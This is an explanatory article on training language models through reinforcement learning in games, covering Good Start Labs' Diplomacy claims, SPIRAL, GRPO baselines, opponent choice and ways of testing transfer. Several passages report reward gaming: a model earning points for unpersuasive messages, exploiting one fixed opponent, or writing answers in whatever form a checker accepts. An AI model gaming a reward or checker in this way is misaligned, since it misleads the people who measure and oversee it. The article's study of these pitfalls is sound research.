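# Games as training environments for planning, writing, humour and honesty in AI models

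## What is the proposal to train AI models on games?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Some companies and researchers now also train these models on board games, card games, word games or video games. The models play the games, and the training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. Most of these trainers do this to improve the models at other tasks. They hope that a model that learns to run a campaign on a map will also plan other work better, and that a model that learns to amuse people in a party game will be funnier elsewhere. Improvement on one task caused by training on a different one is called transfer.

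### Learning from text and learning from reward

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first phase, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The American company Arcee pretrained its model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, according to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview with the company's leaders. A pretrained model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of good responses to imitate, and Arcee used about 230 billion tokens of these. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries something and receives a number,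 the reward, instead of an example to imitate. The training then makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

Noughts and crosses (TicTacToe) illustrates the parts of a game environment. The environment is a small program that sends the model a description of the board in words, and the model replies with the name of a square. The program checks that the move is legal, places the mark, lets the opponent move and sends back the new board. One complete game, from the empty grid to a win or a draw, is an episode. At the end, the program checks for three marks in a row and gives a reward, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This reward is verifiable, meaning that fixed rules compute it without a person or another model judging the play.

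The policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Suppose a model opens on each of the nine squares equally often. Against its present opponent, it wins 60% of the games it opens in the centre and 45% of those it opens at an edge, and it loses the rest. The average reward is then 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for the centre and 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 for an edge. RL moves probability away from the edges and towards the centre, even though nobody has told the model that the centre is a good opening. The later moves are harder to learn from because the model receives only one reward, at the end of the game, for all its moves.

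### What games offer a trainer, and what they lack

Noughts and crosses shows much of the appeal of training AI models on games. Its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can score a million games without paying anyone to read them. Good Start Labs' *AI Research Through Gaming*, a statement by a company that builds games for this purpose, gives clear objectives, measurable outcomes, votes from human players and pressure from opponents as reasons for using games.

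Games can also supply new training data. In *AI Ran Out of Internet. Now It's Learning by Playing Games Again*, Alex Duffy argues that AI developers have used up the public internet and that good new text will take years to accumulate. Duffy is the chief executive of Good Start Labs, so this is also a sales argument. A game program produces a new episode whenever someone runs it, but episodes take computing time, and those of a rich game take a lot. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* describes a training run that needed 95 hours for 3,184 episodes.

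A model can also train through self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does and the game stays difficult. Even then, it soon has nothing more to learn from noughts and crosses, because two perfect players always draw. It can keep improving for much longer at chess, poker or a negotiation game.

Games lack a connection to the work that people want done. Most of that work has no agreed score. No program can use fixed rules to grade a condolence letter or a business plan as 1 or −1, and two experienced readers may well disagree about it. For such tasks, developers often use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people would prefer, and its errors become part of the training. Duffy proposes games because they turn "fuzzy goals into scorable outcomes", but the program scores only the outcome of the game. For example,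 when a party game awards a point to the card that one judge liked best of those on the table, winning that point doesn't show that a model has become funnier in general.

### From single games to language models

The idea predates language models by decades. Alan Turing suggested in the 1940s that computers might learn through games. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. Each system could play only one game. AlphaGo took in a Go position and put out a move, so it could not play noughts and crosses or explain its choices. GoodAI's *Learning to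 learn with video games* describes the same drawback of training on games, that a system gets good at the specific task but its skills do not carry over.

Language models reopened the question because one model can play any game that someone can describe in words. The same weights choose a move in a board game and draft an email, so training on the game can also change the email. This couldn't happen with AlphaGo, which only played Go. Shared weights make transfer possible without making it likely, and they can transfer bad habits as well as useful ones. Duffy is therefore too quick to credit the newer models with "the superpower of generalization".

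### Good Start Labs and its claim

The broadest version of the proposal comes from Good Start Labs, which grew out of AI Diplomacy, a project at Every, a media and software company in New York. Diplomacy is a board game from the 1950s about Europe at the time of the First World War. Seven players each command a country, negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. There are no dice, so players advance mostly by winning allies and eventually deserting them. In June 2025 Duffy and Tyler Marques had language models play it against each other, and almost 50,000 people watched the stream. Researchers asked for the data, and the project then grew into a business. *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), published by Every that October, announced that Good Start Labs had become a separate company with money from the investment firms General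 Catalyst and Inovia, Every, and individual investors, including people at AI laboratories.

According to TBPN Digest's *Dan Shipper spins out Good Start Labs from Every* (2025), a summary of an interview with Every's chief executive, games are supposed to supply training data for planning over long tasks, humour, writing, and "alignment properties like honesty". Every's announcement extends the list to "every frontier task", including coding and learning. Good Start Labs sells to the laboratories that build the leading models. In Every's *We Taught AI to Play Games*, a conversation between Shipper and Duffy, Duffy says the company first measures how a laboratory's model does in a game, as it had done for OpenAI and Cohere, and then offers the game as a place to train away the weaknesses.

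Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, argues that games reward particular behaviours, and that a player who gets good at those behaviours will show them elsewhere. Much of his evidence is about people. A colleague at Every says that StarCraft, a fast strategy game, taught him to cook, because both require starting things at different times so that they finish together. In the earlier essay, Duffy also cites a study in which surgeons with a history of playing video games made 37% fewer errors than colleagues without one. Neither example is strong evidence. The colleague may be right about himself, but his recollection is hard to check, and surgeons who chose to play may have had steadier hands to begin with.

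Shipper asked Duffy what happens in other situations if a laboratory trains a model not to lie in one game. Duffy replied with an analogy from interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models. That research suggests that larger models hold one concept of a word like "large" that is shared across languages, while smaller models hold a separate version for each language. Duffy reasoned that if a model approaches a Diplomacy negotiation as though it were a customer service call, training on one should strengthen something that the other also uses. He offered this conjecture as an intuition. The analogy is also loose, because "large" and its French translation mean the same thing, whereas a bluff about an army in Burgundy and a reply to an angry customer share much less. An experiment would have to measure how much they share.

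Good Start Labs sells what it recommends. The publisher Every owns shares in the company, publishes Duffy's column about it and announced its funding. Inovia's *About Good Start Labs*, which describes millions of players helping to train models "just by playing", comes from a firm that co-led the investment. These interests don't make the claim false, but they make favourable results more likely to be published than disappointing ones. AI Engineer's *Alex Duffy*, a conference biography, is more cautious. It mentions apparent gains in research on corporate filings after work with 1830, a board game about railway finance, but describes them as early work and "not proof of universal transfer".

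### Arcee and the Trinity models

Duffy writes in the February 2026 article that Arcee is using the Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models, including Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights. Arcee's involvement, whether as a customer or a collaborator, would at least show that someone outside the company takes the claim seriously.

Arcee's own accounts of its RL training do not mention games. In *Trinity-Large-Thinking* (Atkins, 2026), the 1 April announcement of the finished reasoning model, chief technology officer Lucas Atkins describes two months of work on fine-tuning and RL, and stresses that the model stays coherent over long runs with many tool calls. He does not mention Diplomacy, Good Start Labs or games of any kind. In the Interconnects interview that accompanied the model's January preview, he said that the RL pipeline still needed a lot more work and that the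 next step was to scale from "ten environments to a hundred", but he named no game while discussing it.

The two sides are compatible. Duffy's article appeared a few days after the preview, while Arcee was expanding its RL, and a Diplomacy environment could easily be one of a hundred. If it was, its effect on the finished model is unknown. To measure that effect, Arcee would have had to train Trinity again without Diplomacy and compare the two models, and it has described no such comparison. Duffy's statement is evidence that the company found a user for its environment, but not that Diplomacy made Trinity better at anything.

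### Testing, producing data and training

People use games for three different purposes, which causes some of the confusion in this area. Duffy conflates them when he calls a game "both the evaluation and the training arena in one". The vendor Gamelab, by contrast, sells benchmarks and RL environments as separate products.

Researchers can also use a game to test a model without training it. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which a model plays the game repeatedly and takes notes, to measure whether its scores rise. Epoch AI picked an obscure game so that models would be unlikely to have memorised it, and argues in *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* that working out an unfamiliar game resembles learning a new job. AI Diplomacy also began as a test, with rankings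 of which models win and which betray their allies. Its results depended heavily on the prompt as well as the model. OpenAI's GPT-5, in a setting with minimal reasoning, ranked very low with the standard prompts and much higher once Duffy's team had tuned them.

Games can also produce data, and this use involves the largest sums of money. General Intuition trains AI agents on recordings of people playing video games. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company gets about two billion clips a year and turned down a $500 million bid from OpenAI for them. By September the company was valued at $6.2 billion, according to *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026). A model can learn from recordings by imitation, much as it learns from text, without ever playing a game or receiving a reward. General Intuition's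 investors are therefore betting on recordings, and their investment shouldn't be counted as support for RL on board games. Every's announcement makes the two easy to confuse because it uses the phrase "reinforcement learning data", which could mean transcripts of finished games, jokes with players' votes attached, or access to the environment itself.

The proposal mainly concerns training by reward, in which the model plays a game and the results change its weights. In the documented Diplomacy run, the model played France against six copies of Grok-4-fast, an xAI model whose weights stayed fixed. It had twelve tools, including ones for submitting orders, sending messages and writing in a diary. Fixed rules determined the reward. The model gained a point for each supply centre (a territory that supports armies) it captured and lost a point for each it gave up. In every phase it also received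 0.2 points for each centre it held above France's starting three, and in movement phases it earned 0.02 points for each message sent.

### Winning a game and gaining a skill

The environment rewards messages whether or not they persuade anyone, and fifty messages earn one point, the same as capturing a centre. A rising reward might come from better planning, but it might equally come from more messages or from tricks that work only on Grok-4-fast. Duffy's headline result, that a model did better at customer support after training on Diplomacy, matters because it measures performance outside the game.

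Noughts and crosses, a simpler example, has only 5,478 positions that can arise in legal play, few enough for a model to memorise a good reply to each. Another model might learn to look ahead, predicting the opponent's reply to each possible move and choosing the move that leaves the fewest threats. Both would play perfectly and earn the same reward, however long they trained. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and need four in a row, the memorised replies would be useless, but looking ahead could still help.

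## How is a language model trained on a game?

Training can't directly reward a model for looking ahead rather than memorising replies, because it uses only the text the model wrote during the game and the score it received. Designers therefore spend much of their effort deciding what the score should reward and which opponents the model should play.

### From a position to a finished game

A training cycle begins with a game played in text. On each turn, the environment sends the model the current position. The model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, then gives its move between markers that a program can find. After the last move, the program stores the game as a series of prompts and replies, along with the score.

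In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (played with three cards) and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources they value differently. Each update of the weights used 128 samples of play. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion weights, 400 updates took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips.

Before a model can learn strategy, it has to produce moves that the program can read. In SPIRAL, the average game lasted 1.69 moves before training, probably because unusable replies ended many games immediately, and 9.55 moves by the end. Trainers often add a separate reward for readable moves. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 0.05 for each valid reply and ended the game with a penalty of 10 after an invalid one. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large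 Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with supervised fine-tuning. The models were trained to imitate the winners' turns from 292 games between existing models, so they could already use the format when RL began.

### The policy gradient

Let θ be the model's weights and J(θ) the average reward the model earns with them. If τ is one complete episode, p(τ) its probability and R(τ) its reward, then J(θ) is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. The trainer needs the gradient, ∇J(θ), which lists for each weight how fast the average reward rises when that weight increases slightly.

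Nobody can add up all possible episodes of a game played in free text. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the usual way around this. By the rules of calculus, ∇p(τ) equals p(τ) ∇log p(τ). The gradient is therefore the average of R(τ) ∇log p(τ) over the episodes that the model plays, and a trainer can estimate an average from a sample. The probability of an episode is a product of the model's choices and the game's responses to them. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the game's terms drop out because they don't depend on the weights. The result is the policy gradient:

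∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ R(τ) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

E is the average over episodes, and Σₜ sums over the model's turns within one episode. For the policy π, the situation sₜ is the text in front of the model at turn t, and the action aₜ is the model's complete reply. The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make that reply more likely. A reward of 1 moves them in that direction, and a reward of −1 moves them the opposite way. The step size depends on the learning rate, which was one millionth in SPIRAL.

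The reply aₜ includes the reasoning as well as the move, so training on a win makes every word of that reasoning more likely. This is why training on a board game can change how a model reasons. The method is crude, because if the model blunders and still wins, training reinforces the blunder. This error averages out only over many games, because blunders are more common in losses.

Trainers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline b, an estimate of the model's expected reward. The difference, A = R − b, is called the advantage and replaces R in the formula. Suppose a model wins 90% of its games and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.8. Training on raw rewards reinforces every move in nine games out of ten, including the bad moves. With a baseline of 0.8, a win counts for only 0.2 and a loss for −1.8. Shen and colleagues show that the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged,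 because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. Raising some must lower others, so the terms containing b cancel on average.

### SPIRAL: one model on both sides

In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is. Every game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so the model learns from both a win and a loss in a single game. But the two roles are often unequal. In noughts and crosses, for example, the first player has an advantage, so winning as the first player is weaker evidence of good play than winning as the second.

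Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each role in each game, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. After every game they update it as a running average:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and then A = R − b

With their setting of α = 0.95, each new result makes up 5% of the average, and the weight of older results gradually shrinks. Suppose the first player's baseline at noughts and crosses is 0.4. A win, with R = 1, moves the baseline to 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43, so the advantage is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. A loss, with R = −1, moves it to 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.33, so the advantage is −1.33. The loss has more than twice the effect of the win because it was less expected. If there are no draws, an average of 0.4 means that the first player wins 70% of games. Wins and losses then balance overall, since 0.7 × 0.57 and 0.3 × 1.33 are both about 0.4. For the second player, whose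 baseline would be near −0.4, a win gives an advantage of 1.33 and a loss gives −0.57.

The baseline has to be updated throughout training because the model changes. Over SPIRAL's training, the first player's share of wins in self-play rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. Later in training, a baseline fixed at the start would have given the first player's moves credit for an advantage that came from going first.

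When Liu and colleagues repeated the training with raw rewards and no role baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it replied with little more than a move such as "bet". They call this thinking collapse. They write in their introduction that it happens after about 200 steps, but in their detailed results they report it within the first 100 updates. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With role baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

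Liu and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients pushed the model into a degenerate habit. The size of the gradients fits this, as they spiked erratically and then dropped to almost zero after step 200. But the experiment compares separate baselines for each role with no baseline, so it doesn't show that the baselines had to be separate. Yuan and colleagues tested that more directly by pooling the roles in their own system. A model trained on noughts and crosses with pooled roles did better as first player in that game than one trained with separate roles (82.7 against 75.3 on a normalised score), and somewhat worse at Connect Four, which it had not trained on. Separate baselines probably help, but having some baseline may be what prevents the collapse.

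### Group-relative training

The other common way to set a baseline is to play from the same starting position several times and average the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for mathematics problems, where the model attempts the same question several times. Earlier systems often trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from each position. GRPO does not need a critic, which saves memory and computation. To train a model on games in which some players conceal their side, He and colleagues fixed the seats and roles for 36 deals at each update and had the model play each deal eight times. The plays differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

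The usual formula, given for example in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, also divides by the spread of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model wins two of eight games, with rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The mean reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5, so each win is 1.5 above the mean and each loss is 0.5 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.75, about 0.87. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives each win an advantage of about 1.73 and each loss an advantage of about −0.58. Training strongly reinforces what the model did in its two wins and mildly discourages what it did in the six losses.

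If the model wins all eight games or loses all eight, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. In practice, a tiny number added to the denominator makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from those games. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens mostly when tasks are much too easy or much too hard, and *NGRPO* (2025) describes a variant called DAPO that discards such groups. A trainer using GRPO therefore needs opponents that the model beats some of the time. With SPIRAL's running average, the model can keep learning from a winning streak for a while. Starting from a baseline of 0.4, the eighth win in a row would still have an advantage of about 0.40, though the advantage shrinks if the wins continue.

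Yuan and colleagues subtract the mean but leave out the division, as do Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) in *GlyphBench*, a collection of more than 360 game tasks. Dividing gives a rare win more weight. If one game in eight is won, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 1.75 without it. If four in eight are won, each winning game's advantage is 1 either way.

A larger group gives a steadier average but uses more games per update. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this on the game Snake with a budget of 6,144 episodes, which allows 192 updates with groups of 32 but 12 with groups of 512. The small groups learned more if the learning rate suited them. On easy Snake, raising the rate from one to five millionths lifted the final score from 0.587 to 0.900, but at ten millionths training collapsed. Results from a single setting can therefore reflect the learning rate as much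 as the game.

Neither way of setting the baseline is clearly better for games. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used each to train a four-billion-weight model on three conversation games. The win rate was 46% with SPIRAL's method and 42% with GRPO's in one game, 17% and 19% in another, and equal in the third.

### Opponents and teammates

A fixed opponent is the simplest choice. Its strength doesn't change, so a rising win rate means that the model is getting better at beating it. A strong opponent can also punish mistakes that a weak player would miss. Good Start Labs used this approach in its Diplomacy run. However, the model may learn the opponent's weaknesses and little else.

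Yuan and colleagues found signs of this when they compared self-play with training against fixed expert opponents. The model trained against a fixed opponent scored higher than the self-play model at noughts and crosses (88.0 against 75.3 when moving first) but lower at Connect Four (20.4 against 30.7). A model trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting, but since the five games are quite different, it seems to me more likely that the model could no longer produce usable moves.

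In self-play, the opponent changes as the model learns. Liu and colleagues also trained models against a fixed opponent, a small Google model called Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The win rate against it climbed from 0% to 62.5%, but performance on reasoning tests levelled off, while self-play kept improving it. Self-play also raised the win rate at noughts and crosses from 17.5% to 54.3% against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which took no part in the self-play. This is better evidence of continued learning than the model's steady 50–52% win rate against its own recent versions, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign of it, because a model that had stopped learning would also win half its games against itself.

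Self-play is less reliable in games of open conversation. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a negotiation game, its reward and the length of its games grew normally, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. The matches had become predictable. If one role always wins, its baseline approaches 1 and the other's approaches −1, so every advantage approaches zero and learning stops, however badly both sides play. To fix this, their method, DEPT, keeps a fast and a slow running average for each role. When the two averages are close and nearly all matches end the same way, DEPT raises the baseline for the common outcome and lowers it for rare ones, so that unusual games count for more in training. In the negotiation game, the model trained with DEPT won about 32% of matches against outside models, compared with 17% for SPIRAL's method.

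In team games, a model can also train in one seat while frozen copies of its earlier self fill the rest of its team. A study by He and colleagues compared this with training the whole team and with self-play, using Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. In the first two arrangements, the opponent was Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model. Self-play improved the model at first but collapsed near step 90, when the model's replies ran on until they hit the length limit, and restarting did not help. All twelve single-seat runs finished without collapsing. A plausible reason is that the other players stay the same, so a change in the results reflects a change in the model being trained.

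The evidence that a model also learns more from single-seat training is weaker. On the games used in training, win rates were 81% after single-seat training and 80% after whole-team training. On three games kept out of training, they were 54% and 47%, but the 54% comes from the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) of the main run. A repeat of the same recipe had fallen to 38% at the same point, and ten runs with a lighter recipe averaged 46%.

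Freezing the teammates also doesn't remove the problem of a fixed opponent. When the model played the side that must stay hidden, its win rate against Gemma rose from 52% to 74% over RL training, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training, stayed at 37.5%. When it played the side that must find the hidden players, its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B rose from 41% to 57%. Self-play has the better record in small two-player games, but a single learning seat is the safer start for conversation games with teams. The trainer should then test the model against opponents that were not used in training.

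### Rewards at the end or along the way

SPIRAL gives a reward only when the game ends. This keeps the reward close to what the trainer cares about, which is winning, and lets the model find its own way to win. However, every move in a game receives the same credit, which becomes a bigger problem as episodes get longer.

When a game gives rewards during play, training can credit each turn separately. In Mini Hanabi, a small cooperative card game, Yuan and colleagues give both players a point for each card played correctly, and credit each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards. If four turns earn 0, 1, 0 and 1, their totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the last two turns get no credit for the point scored before them. Shen and colleagues prove that leaving out earlier rewards doesn't change the average gradient, because a move can't affect what has already happened.

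When Yuan and colleagues went back to one score per game, the model trained on noughts and crosses dropped from 32.1 to 24.2 as second player in that game and from 50.5 to 34.8 at Mini Hanabi, though it improved at Kuhn Poker. The result is hard to interpret because noughts and crosses has no points to win along the way, so the only rewards before the end were for a valid format and short replies. The finer scoring may have taught the model to write short, correctly formatted replies more than it taught it which moves win.

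Each added reward also gives the model a goal besides winning, as the reward for each message did in the Diplomacy run. Intermediate rewards are easiest to justify when they are part of the game's own score, like the points for correctly played cards in Hanabi.

### Text grids, coordinates and pixels

A model can receive a game's spatial layout as a grid of characters, a list of coordinates or an image. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared all three in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and descends through nine floors. In the grid, each character stands for one location, and a legend explains the symbols. The game's original text version lists the contents of all 99 visible cells by coordinates, for example a tree two steps left and one up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the grid, 3.7% with the image and 0.3% with the coordinates.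 Two smaller GPT-5.6 models also did best with the grid.

A grid shows directly which things are next to each other, whereas a model reading coordinates has to reconstruct the map. But the grid version also included the player's absolute position, which may explain part of the gap. Each average comes from five episodes, and the models were not trained on the game. In four other environments, switching to grids raised 12 of 20 average scores, left five unchanged and lowered three.

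Grids lose some detail. In the Craftax version, grass and paths share a symbol, and a creature hides the ground beneath it. Pixels keep the game's appearance and suit a trainer who wants the model to get better at reading images. For a trainer interested in planning, pixels add a second source of failure, because a model may lose because it misread the image.

### Limits on how far the model can move

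Training on a game can damage abilities that the game doesn't use, including the ability to write normally. Many trainers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's choices, where π is the trained model's probability for a choice and π₀ is the frozen copy's. If the starting model chose between two words equally often and the trained model chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. With the weight of 0.02 that He and colleagues used, the penalty for that choice is about 0.007. This is small compared with the reward for a win, but a reply can contain hundreds of such choices.

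The penalty makes training steadier, but it also holds back a model that needs to change a lot to play well. Small games don't always require it. Liu and colleagues set it to zero, and their runs with role baselines stayed stable for 400 updates. The penalty isn't sufficient either, because the models trained by He and colleagues stayed within its limits and still drifted into formulaic messages when training went on too long.

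Clipping restrains how much the model changes while it trains on one batch of games. The model played those games before the update, so they become a poorer guide as its weights change. SPIRAL uses each batch twice and sets a clipping limit of 0.2. Once a token in a reply has become more than 20% likelier than when the model wrote it, a positive advantage no longer pushes its probability up, and a similar limit applies to tokens that training makes less likely. Creus Castanyer and colleagues instead ignore the reward signal for any token whose probability has changed by more than 0.1, and add a small penalty for moving away from the model that played the latest games. That model is replaced as training proceeds, so these limits slow each step without tying the model to its starting point.

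## What would show that a skill learned in games has transferred?

A trainer can give a model the same test before and after it trains on games. A higher score after training is a first sign of transfer. To interpret it, the trainer also needs to know how much the test has in common with the game, and what else about the training could have raised the score.

### Tests at increasing distance from the game

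The easiest test is to have the model play the same game from new starting points, such as card hands that never came up in training. If it wins more of these hands than it did before training, it has learned more than how to play particular hands. This test hardly works for noughts and crosses, because the game has so few positions.

A new opponent makes the test harder, because tricks that work on one player may fail against another. The hidden-side player that He and colleagues trained failed this test. Even a model that passes may rely on knowledge that is useless outside the game, such as which openings are strong.

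Most knowledge specific to one game is no help in a new game of the same kind. A model that moves from noughts and crosses to Connect Four can use only general skills, such as looking ahead or blocking a line. Psychologists call improvement on a closely related task near transfer, and improvement on a loosely related one far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of studying algebra. Getting better at geometry as a result would be near transfer, and getting better at Chinese would be far transfer.

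A model trained on noughts and crosses could be tested on a different kind of game, such as Kuhn Poker, which has no board or lines and hides the opponent's card. Improvement there could come from a general habit, such as comparing several moves before choosing one. But if both games require the move to be written between the same markers, the model may improve only because it has learned to use them and so forfeits fewer games. Testers should therefore count unreadable replies separately from defeats.

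Abstract puzzles have no opponent, so a gain on them would mean that the model reasons better even outside competition. KOR-Bench, for example, is a collection of ciphers, logic problems and other tasks that need little outside knowledge. Puzzles still resemble games, though, because their rules are complete and each has a right answer.

School and exam problems also require knowledge. A board game can't teach a model the formula for the volume of a cone, so a gain on such problems means the model makes better use of knowledge it already had. Researchers like these tests because they have answer keys and many published scores. But the problems are also widely available online, so they may have been in the model's pretraining data.

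Buyers of game environments care most about how a model performs on real work. Such work usually has no answer key, so people or other models have to grade it, ideally without knowing which version of the model wrote which reply. If a model gave better customer support after training on Diplomacy, that would be valuable even if nobody could explain the improvement. But it would not show that the model had become a better planner, because the replies might simply be longer or more polite, and success at one job is weak evidence of success at others.

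If skills transfer because tasks have something in common, gains should usually be smaller on tasks that are less like the training game. If a model trained on noughts and crosses improves at algebra but not at Connect Four, it has probably learned something other than skill at games, such as how to state its final answer more clearly. Results on several tasks with varying similarity to the game, including those where nothing changed, are therefore more informative than one impressive score.

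### Gains from random rewards

A trainer can easily credit an improvement to the wrong cause, as research on mathematics shows. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In the February 2026 revision, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 percentage points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Only the remaining 7.7 points can be credited to the information about which answers were right.

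This is surprising, because a coin toss reinforces right and wrong answers equally often, so the average push towards any answer in the policy gradient is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, which stops the push once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. Training can therefore strengthen habits that the model already has. This model often writes out a solution as program code without running it, a habit that goes together with better results in mathematics. It did so in 65% of its answers at first and in over 90% after training with spurious rewards.

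Other researchers dispute this explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated limits on the effect of clipping and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right because it produces few wrong answers for them to reinforce. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues blame the training algorithm more broadly. In their test with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever the model had preferred at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

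*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the starting model matters too. It used OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Two checkpoints were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so neither had an advantage by chance. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average on arithmetic problems, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. The cause of these gains remains unsettled, but a trainer can check for the effect without knowing its cause.

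The effect also depends on the model and the task. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards often fail to help Llama and OLMo models, although Chen and colleagues did see gains in some Llama models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, compared several rewards on a general Qwen model and a Llama model. For the mathematics test they trained the models on mathematics problems, and for BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, they trained them on a separate collection of logic puzzles. The "format only" reward ignores whether the answer is right. The scores are percentages:

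| Test and model | Untrained | Correct rewards | Format only | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 71.0 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| BBH, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2 | 62.7 | 44.4 | 32.7 |
| BBH, Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6 | 49.1 | 36.4 | 32.1 |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model made about half of its gain without information about which answers were right. On BBH, only correct rewards helped, and they helped both models. The BBH result is good evidence that practice on one set of puzzles can improve reasoning on another, and it shows that comparing against random rewards can support a claim of transfer as well as undermine one.

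If Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points on MATH-500 after training on a board game, that would not be strong evidence of far transfer, because the same model gained more when it was trained with rewards assigned at random.

### Low starting scores and leaked questions

A gain can also look large because the untrained model's score was understated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores reported for the untrained models with those from Qwen's developers and from a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did in a proper test. Unsuitable prompts, poor settings and programs that fail to find the answer in a reply can all lower the starting score.

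The program that marks the answers can also be at fault. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) audited four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form. A model that learns to write "1/2" when the checker expects that form will score higher without getting any better at mathematics.

A better set-up might raise the trained model's score too, which weakens comparisons between scores from different evaluations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing the same Qwen models with and without the official chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. The template sharply lowered the scores of the untrained base models, and much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the performance Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without the template.

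Shao's team similarly report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt improved the untrained model by 19.4%. If that figure is in percentage points, like their others, the gain is nearly as large as the one from random rewards.

A separate problem is that the test questions may have been in a model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test that appeared after the Qwen model's release, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. A general Qwen2.5 model, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the missing question about powers of two and solved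 it. The problem was almost certainly in its pretraining data.

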